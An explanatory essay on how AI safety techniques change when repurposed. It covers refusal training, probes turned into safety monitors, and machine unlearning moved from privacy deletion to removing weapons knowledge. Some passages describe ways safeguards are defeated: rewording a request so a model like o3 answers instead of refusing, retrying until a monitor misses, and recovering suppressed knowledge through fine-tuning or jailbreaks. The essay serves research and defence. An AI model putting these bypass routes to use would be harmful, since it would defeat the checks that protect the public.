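# When an alignment technique built for one goal is used for another

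## What a technique carries with it when its goal changes

In AI safety, repurposing means using a technique for a goal other than the one its designers had in mind and tested it for. The designers' purpose is the technique's original goal, and the later purpose is its new goal. Repurposing is common. Researchers who wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from language models adopted deletion methods that others had developed for privacy. Defences against doctored images were later used against chatbot misuse, and companies now use tools for explaining a model's inner workings to help monitor models in service. These were reasonable choices, but a technique has built-in assumptions about the problem its designers were solving, and these remain, usually unstated, when the problem changes.

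### How a model learns, and learns to refuse

A language model predicts text. Given a passage split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes how probable each possible next token is. It does this with a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a program feeds the network real text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, puts the training text for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens, including web pages, reference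 works, source code and "synthetic" text written by other models.

What comes out of pretraining can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into one by post-training, much of which is fine-tuning: further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning the examples are pairs, a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, and the training program minimises the average over all pairs of

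$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to each token of the answer after the prompt and the answer so far. This is the pretraining objective again, on different data. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the answer. The model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better-graded kind more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes using it to teach models to work through a problem in a "chain of thought" before they answer. Human judgement enters post-training too: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 mentions paid workers who, among other things, select the answers they prefer.

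Developers also teach refusal at this stage. The simplest method is to mix ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts that are answered with a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on experiments from 2023, gives the rule of thumb that if about 5% of the examples are refusals, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. This training adds refusal on top of the model's capabilities, and the knowledge from pretraining remains. Anthropic, for example, has a "helpful-only" version of its model with no safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

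Which requests a model refuses depends on what its training rewarded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked OpenAI's model o3 for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when they worded the request like a dry engineering exercise, but refused when they worded it a little more bluntly, although both prompts asked for the same information. They concluded that refusal training had taught the model to judge the intent behind a request, and had taught it much less about which answers are dangerous. For GPT-5 they therefore scored the answer itself, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so that a truly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made answers safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses,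 and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. OpenAI still uses refusals, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a refusal boundary that becomes stricter for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

While a network processes an input, each of its units computes a number called an activation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a study of an image-recognition network, describes activations as numerical values of how much each neuron fired, and adds that in raw form they mean little to a human reader. Activations are different for every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The model has to compute activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra compute. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and detects some property, such as whether a conversation is about weapons. OpenAI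 serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with "activation classifiers" for sensitive domains, which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

### When a new use is a new goal

Much of what engineers call transfer leaves a technique's goal unchanged. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) studies moving a probe from one language model and dataset to another, where it does the same job. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies a smaller change, in which the model and task stay the same and only the serving set-up differs. The hardware may process a different number of requests together or calculate to a different number of digits, and both changes alter the activations slightly. Across 768 probes, the verdicts were stable when the input text was fixed, but when the model wrote its own text, the small numerical differences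 could change that text and therefore the verdict.

A tool can fail on these engineering problems, but its testers know what to look for because the old measure of success is still the right one. They can run the probe on the new model and count the errors.

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a diagnostic technique, a way to find out what information a simple linear formula can read from a model's internal states, and at which layer. Researchers later adapted it into a safety monitor. The formula, the training procedure and the model can all stay the same in this change, but people need something different from the result. A diagnostic probe that misses one case in ten is still good evidence that the information is there, whereas an attacker facing a monitor with the same miss rate can keep trying until an attempt goes undetected.

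It is sometimes unclear whether a technique's goal has changed or only its dataset. Moving an abuse filter from English to Finnish changes the dataset, but moving it from a gaming forum to a children's helpline might change the goal, depending on whether "abuse" still means the same thing there. A workable test is whether the old definition of success, applied word for word in the new setting, would satisfy the people who now rely on the tool. If it would, the goal has stayed the same.

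Su, Wang and Chang (2026), in *Structuring Relations Among Learning Paradigms via Protocol–Objective–Resource Reductions*, ask when a method that succeeds in one kind of machine learning can be converted into one that succeeds in another. The new setting must be able to reproduce the data the old method received, success in the old sense must imply success in the new sense, and the conversion must not hide extra resource use. Sharing an architecture or a training algorithm is not enough. They also prove that a stricter objective can raise the number of examples even the best learner needs, when the data, the permitted learners and the way resources are counted all stay the same. Their theorems concern worst cases in settings such as supervised and continual learning, so they can't establish whether a particular safety tool will work for a new goal. The conditions are still a useful checklist,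 but security uses must also account for an opponent, which Su and colleagues had no reason to include.

### Four questions for any repurposed technique

One can find the assumptions in a technique by asking the same four questions for its original goal and for its new one.

1. What should the technique protect, remove or detect?
2. Against whom, or against what?
3. How do people judge whether it has succeeded?
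4. What does success guarantee, and for how long?

The answer to the second question is a threat model, which is a statement of who the adversary is, what they can do and what counts as success for them. Some techniques have no adversary in their original setting. For example, a researcher using a diagnostic probe has to guard against noise and her own mistakes, while the operator of a monitor may have to guard against a person trying to evade it.

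The pyrotechnics example shows why the third question matters more than it may seem to. Two teams could both call their work "safety training" and disagree about whether o3 passed, because one judges only the request and the other judges the answer. o3's response to the engineering version would pass the first team's test, since the wording gave no clear sign of malice, but fail the second's.

For the fourth question, a guarantee is what a technique's users may rely on as long as its assumptions hold. Some guarantees rest on a mathematical proof, which remains valid, though its assumptions can stop being true of the system in use. Others rest on measurement, and these can become outdated very quickly when there is an adversary, so passing a test once is not enough. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and it planned to keep running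 automated attacks for as long as the models are in use.

### The portability trap

Concerns about moving tools from one problem to another predate most of the borrowing of techniques in AI safety. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses researchers' attempts to make fair the software that courts, lenders and employers use to make decisions about people. One of the five mistakes it describes, the portability trap, is failing to see that an algorithmic solution for one social context may mislead, give wrong results or do harm in another.

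Their example is a classifier that gives a yes-or-no prediction. The same algorithm can predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default, or a job applicant will be a bad employee. These are the same task in programming terms, with data going in and a prediction coming out, but they differ a good deal in human terms, beginning with the consequences of a mistake. A résumé screen that wrongly lets a candidate through means an extra interview for the employer, whereas a court's risk score that wrongly marks someone as dangerous can keep that person locked up.

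Selbst and colleagues think capable people make this mistake largely because of what programmers learn to admire. Introductory courses present a system as a black box that can be described entirely by its inputs and outputs. Programmers regard code that works anywhere as more useful, more skilful and even more beautiful than code for a single purpose. The standard machine-learning libraries sort their tools by type of task (classification, clustering, regression), so someone with a new problem can look up the type and find a ready-made tool. This usually works well, since nobody has to reinvent regression for every dataset, and a tool with thousands of users has had many of its bugs found. But code becomes portable by leaving out the context, which people need in order to notice that an assumption no longer fits.

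Testing the tool on fresh data only partly solves the problem. Machine learning has methods for handling distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a tool and the data it processes in use. Selbst and colleagues object that these methods treat context only as a change in the statistics of inputs and labels. Those statistics can look normal even when the label now stands for the wrong thing.

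They borrow an older example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed there. The engineers had allowed for different local standards of electric port, which they saw as part of engineering, but they had not considered how people in a village might share a generator, or how they metered and paid for electricity.

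Formal guarantees are exposed to the same problem. Suppose the makers of a risk score promise that courts using certain cut-offs will keep the racial disparity in outcomes below some percentage. Judges follow such scores only some of the time, however. Once a judge overrides a few recommendations, the effective cut-offs change, and the promise may no longer hold even though the software is the same. Labels can also lead to misuse. Calling code "fair" encourages other people to use it without asking what it was fair for, and "robust" or "unlearned" could have the same effect.

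Applying this idea to AI safety also repurposes it, so that use deserves the same scrutiny. Selbst and colleagues argue from cases and from the sociology of technology, and do not measure how often portable tools fail. Fairness is also an unusually contested goal. People disagree much less about whether a chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent, and a tool with a goal that clear may well transfer better than a "fair" classifier does. It is safe to carry over the mechanism, in which design choices that were right for one setting are invisible in the finished tool and wrong for the next setting.

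De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, extend the idea to the whole organisation around a piece of software. A misabstraction is a simplified picture of a problem that leaves out critical context and causes trouble when a product built on it is used in the original setting. Designers simplify the problem this way to make it manageable. Analysing a case means identifying the frame in which the omission occurs (the algorithm, its day-to-day operation, the organisation, or the laws and norms around it), the missing factor, the mismatch it creates between design and use, the resulting limitation in the product, and the consequence.

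Their test case was a set of tender documents from the Dutch public employment service, which wanted a system to match jobseekers with vacancies. The documents said that the quality of matches would increase but set no metric or minimum. They covered privacy law at length but did not mention discrimination law. The system did not exist yet, so the problems were predicted rather than observed. It was also meant for one particular site, so a gap between laboratory and use can open without any repurposing. Changing the goal adds another gap, because the omissions, if they were ever justified, were justified only for the original goal.

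### Silent failure

The feedback process in the Dutch case is especially relevant to safety tools. Caseworkers were supposed to tell the developers about bad matches, but it was unclear from the documents whether caseworkers would be able to see why the system had made a match. If they can't, they may well send no feedback. De Troya and colleagues point out that the developers could then take the silence as a sign that the system works.

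A failure is silent when an assumption no longer holds in the new use but the usual tests still pass. Everybody could see Akrich's generators fail, but a safety tool's failure often goes unseen because what it misses is by definition what nobody noticed.

Suppose a company's spam filter catches 99% of junk mail, and the security team starts using it to flag threats against staff. The filter works because junk mail is sent in bulk, with recycled wording, strange links and unknown senders. But someone who wants to frighten a former colleague writes a single message in ordinary words, from an address the colleague recognises, so the filter misses it. Every week the dashboard still correctly shows that the filter catches 99% of junk mail. An employee who reviews the flagged messages will even find some real threats, because extortion emails do go out in bulk. Neither check covers the threats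 that matter, which reach people's inboxes unflagged.

Repurposing a technique is often sensible, and some of the best-known transfers in AI safety have worked, at least for part of what people hoped from them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reviews evidence that probes can reliably detect high-stakes conversations and signs of deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read the text. The imaginary company's filter might work well too, but the company would have to collect some real threats, including ones the filter had let through, and retrain the filter on them before anyone relied on it.

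## Machine unlearning: from deleting personal data to removing dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning is a set of methods for making a trained model behave as though it had never seen part of its training data. Researchers developed it so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. Since about 2024 they have also used it to try to remove knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks from language models.

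### Deleting a person's data from a model

A database keeps each record in one place, so deleting a record is easy. In a neural network, every training example changes many weights slightly, and each change depends on all the changes before it, so nobody can later identify which part of the network came from one person's file.

Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. A member of their lab had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". Google kept sending him news about the show even after he deleted the search. In one of the more serious cases they cited, attackers tracked changes in the recommendations on the book site LibraryThing and inferred six purchases per user with 90% accuracy for over a million users.

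The law added to the pressure to develop unlearning methods. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the right to erasure or "right to be forgotten", lets people make a company delete their personal data, with some exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the article also covers models trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still in dispute.

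Cao and Yang's solution works for algorithms that use the training data only through a few totals. For example, a spam filter might count how often each word occurs in junk mail and in ordinary mail. To forget a message, the operator subtracts its words from the counts and recomputes the filter. For a malware detector called Zozzle, retraining without one bad sample took over a day, while subtracting the sample took less than a second. The method doesn't carry over to neural networks because they are not trained through such totals.

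The obvious remedy for a neural network is to throw it away and train a new one without the deleted data, which is slow and expensive. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, found a way to retrain only part of the system. It has to be in place from the start of training:

1. Divide the training data into $k$ separate shards, so that each example is in exactly one of them.
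2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let no information pass between the models.
3. Within a shard, divide the data again into $m$ slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then on the first two slices and save again, and so on until the model has seen the whole shard.
4. To answer a query, ask all $k$ models and take a majority vote.
5. When someone asks for a deletion, find the shard and slice that hold the example. Go back to the weights saved just before that slice came in, and train onwards from there without the example.

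For a single request, the best possible speed-up over full retraining is $(m+1)k/2$, or 510 with 20 shards of 50 slices. In practice, many requests arrive and affect many shards at once, so the measured gains were much smaller. With the same division of the data, Bourtoule and colleagues deleted 8 examples from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 examples from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. In both cases, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from networks already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

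In return, the method guarantees that no trace of the deleted example remains, because neither the retrained model nor the other models ever saw it. Bourtoule and colleagues declined to consider unlearning as a cure for poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples in the training data, because a victim only needs the damage undone and their guarantee was far stricter than that. However, the guarantee covers only the particular examples named for deletion, not anything else the model has learned.

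### What retraining equivalence means

Sharding can't help with a model that somebody has already trained in the ordinary way. For such models researchers settled for an approximation: alter the weights directly, and aim for a result that nobody can tell apart from a model retrained without the deleted data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, meaning the examples whose influence has to go. An unlearning method $U$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning for a training procedure $A$ if, for every $D$, every $F$ within it and every set $R$ of possible models,

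$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and

$$\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] + \delta.$$

Here $A(D \setminus F)$ is the model trained on everything except the forget set, and $U(A(D), F, D)$ is the model trained on everything and then put through unlearning. Both are random, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The definition therefore compares two distributions of models, and we can't tell whether it holds from a single pair of models. $R$ could be, for example, all the models that complete "Susan's phone number is" correctly. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, neither may exceed the other by more than about 10.5%. $\delta$ is a small extra allowance for rare events. If both are zero, the two distributions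 are identical, the standard that Bourtoule and colleagues' sharding meets. The form of the definition comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a result.

In practice, researchers commonly check a deletion with membership inference, a test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. Most versions rely on the probability that the model assigns to the example, which tends to be higher for text it was trained on. The tester compares deleted examples with similar ones that were never in the training data. If she can't tell the two groups apart better than by guessing, the deletion passes the test.

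This test suited the privacy goal well. Someone who learns that a patient's file was in the training data of a cancer clinic's model has learned something private, even if the model never outputs the file. The test also fits the definition. Suppose a tester raises an alarm whenever a model looks as though it was once trained on the example, and let $R$ be the set of models that set off her alarm. By the second inequality, her rate of correct alarms on unlearned models is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times her rate of false alarms on retrained ones, plus $\delta$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$ and she raises false alarms on 5% of retrained models, she catches at most about 5.5% of unlearned models, whatever test she uses.

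Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe running a good membership test on a large language model as an unsolved problem. They still regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because the data to remove are specific and identifiable.

### Ten documents out of a thousand

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 documents about one virus, and the people who wrote 10 of them ask for deletion. Before the deletion, the model answers 80% of a quiz on the virus correctly. A model retrained without those 10 would probably still score about 80%, since the other 990 contain nearly everything in them. A perfectly unlearned model must match the retrained model, so it would also score about 80%.

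This fully meets the privacy goal but does nothing for someone who wanted the model to stop knowing about the virus. If the method had pushed the quiz score down to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions, it would have met that person's goal but failed the privacy definition, because anybody could use the quiz to tell the resulting model from the retrained one.

Triantafillou and colleagues use an earlier measure of memorisation to explain which documents would affect a trained model. An example's memorisation score is the probability that the model predicts it correctly after training on all the data, minus that probability after training without the example. A sentence about the virus's shape might score $0.90 - 0.89 = 0.01$, because hundreds of other documents say the same thing. A patient's name that occurs in only one document might score $0.70 - 0 = 0.70$. Deleting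 both should stop the model from predicting the name but hardly change its predictions about the virus's shape. If every example in the forget set scores near zero, the correct way to delete them is to leave the model as it is.

Membership inference has the same limitation. The test might find no sign of the 10 deleted documents while the model still draws on the other 990. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a tester could detect this by running it on other documents about the topic, but the standard procedure covers only the forget set.

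### The move to hazardous knowledge

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a deeper defence than refusal training, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal dangerous knowledge if that knowledge has been removed. They had in mind malicious users who reach the model through a company's interface and may have permission to fine-tune it. The company would unlearn the hazardous material before serving the model.

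*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced a set of four-choice questions meant to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) questions cost over $200,000 to write and span biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, and experts screened out anything sensitive. An early release had 4,157 questions, and the version in the conference abstract has 3,668.

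Li and colleagues saw that their problem differed from deleting personal data, where the full list of what to remove is known. They had only a sample of texts and wanted the removal to extend to the entire domain, so they built a new method called CUT. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the project simplified CUT in April 2024 into Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which performed similarly.

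RMU needs two collections of text. The forget texts are about the hazardous subject, and the retain texts are about ordinary things. (For CUT, Li and colleagues used biology papers and filtered GitHub documents as the first, and Wikipedia text as the second.) RMU then works on the activations at one chosen layer. On forget texts, training pushes them towards a fixed random vector, and on retain texts it holds them close to those of an untouched copy of the model. In symbols, it minimises

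$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r) \rVert^2,$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the activations of the altered and original models, $x_f$ and $x_r$ are forget and retain texts, $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how large the noise is, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else. When a question about a pathogen comes in, the layers above the chosen one receive noise where they would normally receive an encoding of the question.

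According to the *Zephyr RMU* model card, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on its cybersecurity questions. Random guessing would score 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Older unlearning methods did much worse at the new job. Li and colleagues tried three of them on the same model, where CUT had brought the biology score from 65.5% down to 29.3%:

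| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |

CUT damaged more than the model's knowledge of weapons. Scores on college biology and computer science held up, but scores on the MMLU topics of virology and computer security dropped sharply. The questions on those two topics cover introductory material that doctors and security staff need. Li and colleagues suggested that companies could serve the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved professionals.

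### What a low score shows

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score may still be safe if it can't combine the facts into a plan. This reading is sensible for a model that nobody has tampered with, since a small model that guesses the answers on a virology exam most likely doesn't know virology.

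The inference is weaker after training that lowers the score. The questions only establish that the model no longer picks the right letter in that format. It might have lost the knowledge, or it might still have it but be unable to use it on inputs that look hazardous. RMU's design makes the second explanation quite plausible. CUT changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, so whatever the rest of the network had stored about the subject was still there. Barez and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that much of the effect of representation misdirection comes from noise the model injects when it detects a harmful context, rather than from the removal of knowledge.

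Li and colleagues did look for hidden knowledge. They trained linear probes on the unlearned models' activations at every layer, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at identifying the right answers. On 122 especially sensitive biology questions that they had held back from publication, the models' scores fell about as far as on the public ones. They also ran an automated jailbreak search on one prompt from each of the two domains. The search succeeded against the original models in under 50 steps, while the unlearned models were still producing gibberish after 2,500. They called this "a signal towards the resilience of CUT", which is fair for two prompts. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the work, made a stronger claim on its page *The WMDP Benchmark*, writing that "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information".

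Later testers recovered much of the knowledge. One group applied several unlearning methods to three sets of facts that models had learned in pretraining, then tried to recover the facts. After the recovery attempt, no method had come close to halving the models' accuracy, even on facts the attempt had not touched. Barez and colleagues review other studies in which removed knowledge returned after a little further training, sometimes on harmless, unrelated text. Unlearning that relies on a list of harmful examples also generalises poorly to disguised requests. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of unlearning to four small open models while also training them on medical tasks. Direct harmful questions then succeeded 0% of the time, but jailbreak prompts succeeded between 21% and 42% of the time.

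Both of the usual checks missed this failure, because the benchmark score fell nearly to chance and general ability survived. Unlearning had relied on the assumption that the forget set contains everything that must be removed. That is true by definition when a person asks for her own records to be deleted, but it stopped being true when a few thousand papers were used to represent a field of biology.

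### Removal and suppression

Cooper and colleagues attribute the trouble to the use of one name, unlearning, for two different aims. Removal means taking examples out of the training data and producing a model that never learned from them. Suppression means stopping a model from producing certain outputs, by altering it or adding filters around it. Most of what people call unlearning in generative AI is suppression, which in their view has more in common with alignment training than with deletion.

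Removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs are not interchangeable. A suppressed model may still contain the information, which matters if the law requires the data to be deleted. And a model that never saw certain data may still produce the same content. Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model produces an image that a court could well find too similar to the original.

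They explain this by distinguishing observed information, such as a particular document the model was shown, from latent information, which the model derives by combining what it has seen. Removal applies to observed information, but it can't target latent information or broad concepts such as "how to synthesize a toxic molecule". A high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and almost nobody would want a model without high-school chemistry. Users can also paste removed information into a prompt, and a model that reasons well may be able to use it as if it had never been removed.

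### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues instead distinguish the examples in the forget set from the subject those examples represent. They compare this to the difference between training, which fits a model to a particular dataset, and learning, which is supposed to carry over to new cases. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition describes exactly this, so it is a definition of untraining despite its usual name. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour.

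For unlearning in their sense they sketch a second definition. Let $F_{\text{full}}$ be every example in the training data that reflects the unwanted behaviour, and let the forget set $F$ be a representative part of it. Unlearning succeeds if

$$U(A(D), F, D) \quad \text{is indistinguishable from} \quad A(D \setminus F_{\text{full}}).$$

In the virus example, the method receives 10 documents and must produce a model like one trained without any of the 1,000. If the forget set contains all 1,000, the two definitions agree. They differ when the forget set is only a sample, and methods designed for untraining work badly in that case. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments on corrupted training data in which such methods worked when the researchers put all the bad examples in the forget set, but failed catastrophically when they had found only some of them.

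RMU doesn't clearly meet the second definition either. A model that had never read about virology would presumably still recognise the words in a virology question and make a reasonable guess. Li and colleagues' unlearned models produced gibberish under attack, which is easy to distinguish from such a guess.

Triantafillou and colleagues admit that the second definition can also be difficult to apply, because in practice nobody may be able to list $F_{\text{full}}$. Researchers often don't control the training data of large pretrained models, and the texts in their forget set might never have been part of it. Some abilities also have no natural set of examples. For example, a vision model's ability to detect edges comes from practically every picture it has seen.

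### Rebuilding what was removed

Meeting the second definition perfectly would not make a model safe. If a developer removed all 1,000 documents on the virus, the model would keep its general knowledge of biology, its laboratory methods and its ability to reason, and it might be able to work out part of what the documents contained. Barez and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using unlearning for safety. They argue that knowledge of single facts is fairly local, but a capability comes from combining many facts, most of them harmless, so it can return after the dangerous facts are gone. For example, a model that doesn't know a certain exploit might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts.

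How much models can rebuild in this way is an empirical question, but Barez and colleagues rely more on argument than on measurement. CommonCanvas shows that something similar happens with images, though a cartoon mouse in a holiday snapshot is much easier to recover than a laboratory protocol. How much a model can rebuild also depends on the subject. It can't derive an arbitrary fact, like a phone number, from other knowledge, but it can derive a chemical route that follows from general principles, and the better it reasons, the more such routes it can find. So a removal that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one, even if the same method deleted everything it was meant to.

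Removing more knowledge can create other risks. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may miss them in the code it writes or reviews.

### Who keeps the word

To settle the confusion, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose reserving "machine unlearning" for its original meaning, which is removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set so that the result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without it. Work on hazards should, in their view, use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal training. They class RMU as obfuscation because it makes a model unreliable on certain inputs by distorting its activations, and they describe WMDP as a test of capability suppression.

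Their proposal and that of Triantafillou and colleagues point in opposite directions:

| | Removing the influence of particular examples | Stopping a model from using a whole subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | removal | mostly output suppression |
| Triantafillou and colleagues | untraining | unlearning |
| Yoon and colleagues | machine unlearning | suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal |

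The choice of words reflects a disagreement about what hazard removal is. Triantafillou and colleagues treat a hazard as a set of training examples, though one that is hard to list, so a model retrained without them can still serve as the standard. Yoon and colleagues treat hazard removal as a matter of policy. Somebody has to decide whether "forget bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or much of chemistry as well, and the answer can't be found in the training data. Yoon and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument for WMDP, since its makers used their judgement to choose which knowledge was mainly offensive, and left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they doubted that the benefit was worth the loss. The retrained standard could still be useful in small experiments, where researchers control all the data and can build the comparison model.

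Yoon and colleagues' best evidence that the word matters is the history of TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024. TOFU specifies a forget set and supplies a reference model retrained without it. Its main measure, forget quality, uses a truth ratio, which compares the probability a model gives to the correct answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong ones. Forget quality is a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models produce the same distribution of these ratios, which is close to the original privacy definition. Some later papers kept TOFU's questions but left out the retrained model, and counted unlearning as successful if the model stopped reproducing the right answers.

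That omission changes what the benchmark rewards. Under the original scoring, a model that refuses every question about the forget set does badly, because a retrained model would still try to answer and would sometimes be partly right. Without the retrained model as a reference, the refusing model gets a perfect score. Researchers had repurposed the benchmark, under the same name, in much the same way as the technique it was testing.

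TOFU's facts are also invented, and models learn them by fine-tuning just before the test, which may make unlearning look better than it is. The recovery experiments on pretraining facts included a fourth dataset of made-up names and birthdays, which the testers had fine-tuned into the model. Unlearning did appear to remove that information. This was only one dataset, though, and nobody has yet established whether the late fine-tuning or the randomness of the birthdays caused the different result.

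### Is it enough for the model not to answer?

A company that serves a model through an interface might reasonably consider all this irrelevant, because its users see only outputs. If no user can get weapons advice out of the model, it hardly matters whether the knowledge is absent or merely inaccessible. Yoon and colleagues accept most of this argument, saying that not disclosing the information is valuable and often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs.

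The reply holds as long as the company keeps the weights to itself, lets nobody fine-tune the model without checks, and has tested the suppression against people trying to bypass it. It fails for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain those. The original case for unlearning is also weaker if the technique only suppresses knowledge. Li and colleagues wanted unlearning because attackers can bypass refusals and filters but can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. Suppression would be one more safeguard of the kind they hoped to improve on. It could still be worth having, since an attacker who gets past a refusal may not get past scrambled activations, but the company can't rely on it as a last line of defence.

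### Newer methods

Much of the recent work tries to suppress knowledge more precisely. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises existing RMU-style methods for disturbing activations without regard to what they encode, and proposes a selective version. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) objects that nobody can interpret RMU's changes to the weights. It instead uses sparse autoencoders to break activations into parts that are easier to interpret, and holds chosen parts at a fixed value.

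Because a list of harmful things is never complete, Sasaki and colleagues instead listed what the model should keep and trained it to forget everything else. They had the model generate text, then pushed its predictions on that text towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. At the same time, they trained the model normally on the tasks to be kept, such as answering medical questions. When an input produces a nearly uniform prediction, the system returns a fixed refusal. On one small Llama model, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from over 50% to 0.3% or less, while average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions went from 36.7% to 36.1%.

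This avoids the problem of an incomplete forget set, but it leaves a model that is good for only one job. Sasaki and colleagues say it suits a medical or teaching assistant better than a general one. The jailbreaks were 20 types of prompt from earlier research, none designed to defeat this method. A medical assistant also has to keep its knowledge of biology, so for biological weapons the boundary problem remains, now within the material to be retained.

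Distillation after unlearning is meant to produce a model without the hazardous knowledge that suppression leaves in the weights. The developer suppresses the knowledge in one model, then trains a second network to imitate the first one's outputs. The second network starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit the knowledge that remains in the first. It can acquire that knowledge only if the outputs reveal it or if it learns enough other information to infer it.

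## Adversarial robustness: from altered images to jailbreak defence

If unlearning worked completely, a jailbreak could not extract the unlearned information. Developers also try to stop jailbreaks from working at all, and much of what they know about this comes from research on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. Around 2013, researchers discovered that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. They call such a picture an adversarial example, and they call a network adversarially robust if it still labels such pictures correctly.

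### What the attacker may change

A digital photograph stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, once for each of three colours. In the most studied version of the problem, the attacker may change all of these numbers, but none by more than 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If we rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, the limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. An adversarial example for a classifier $f$ and a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ is then any picture $x'$ with

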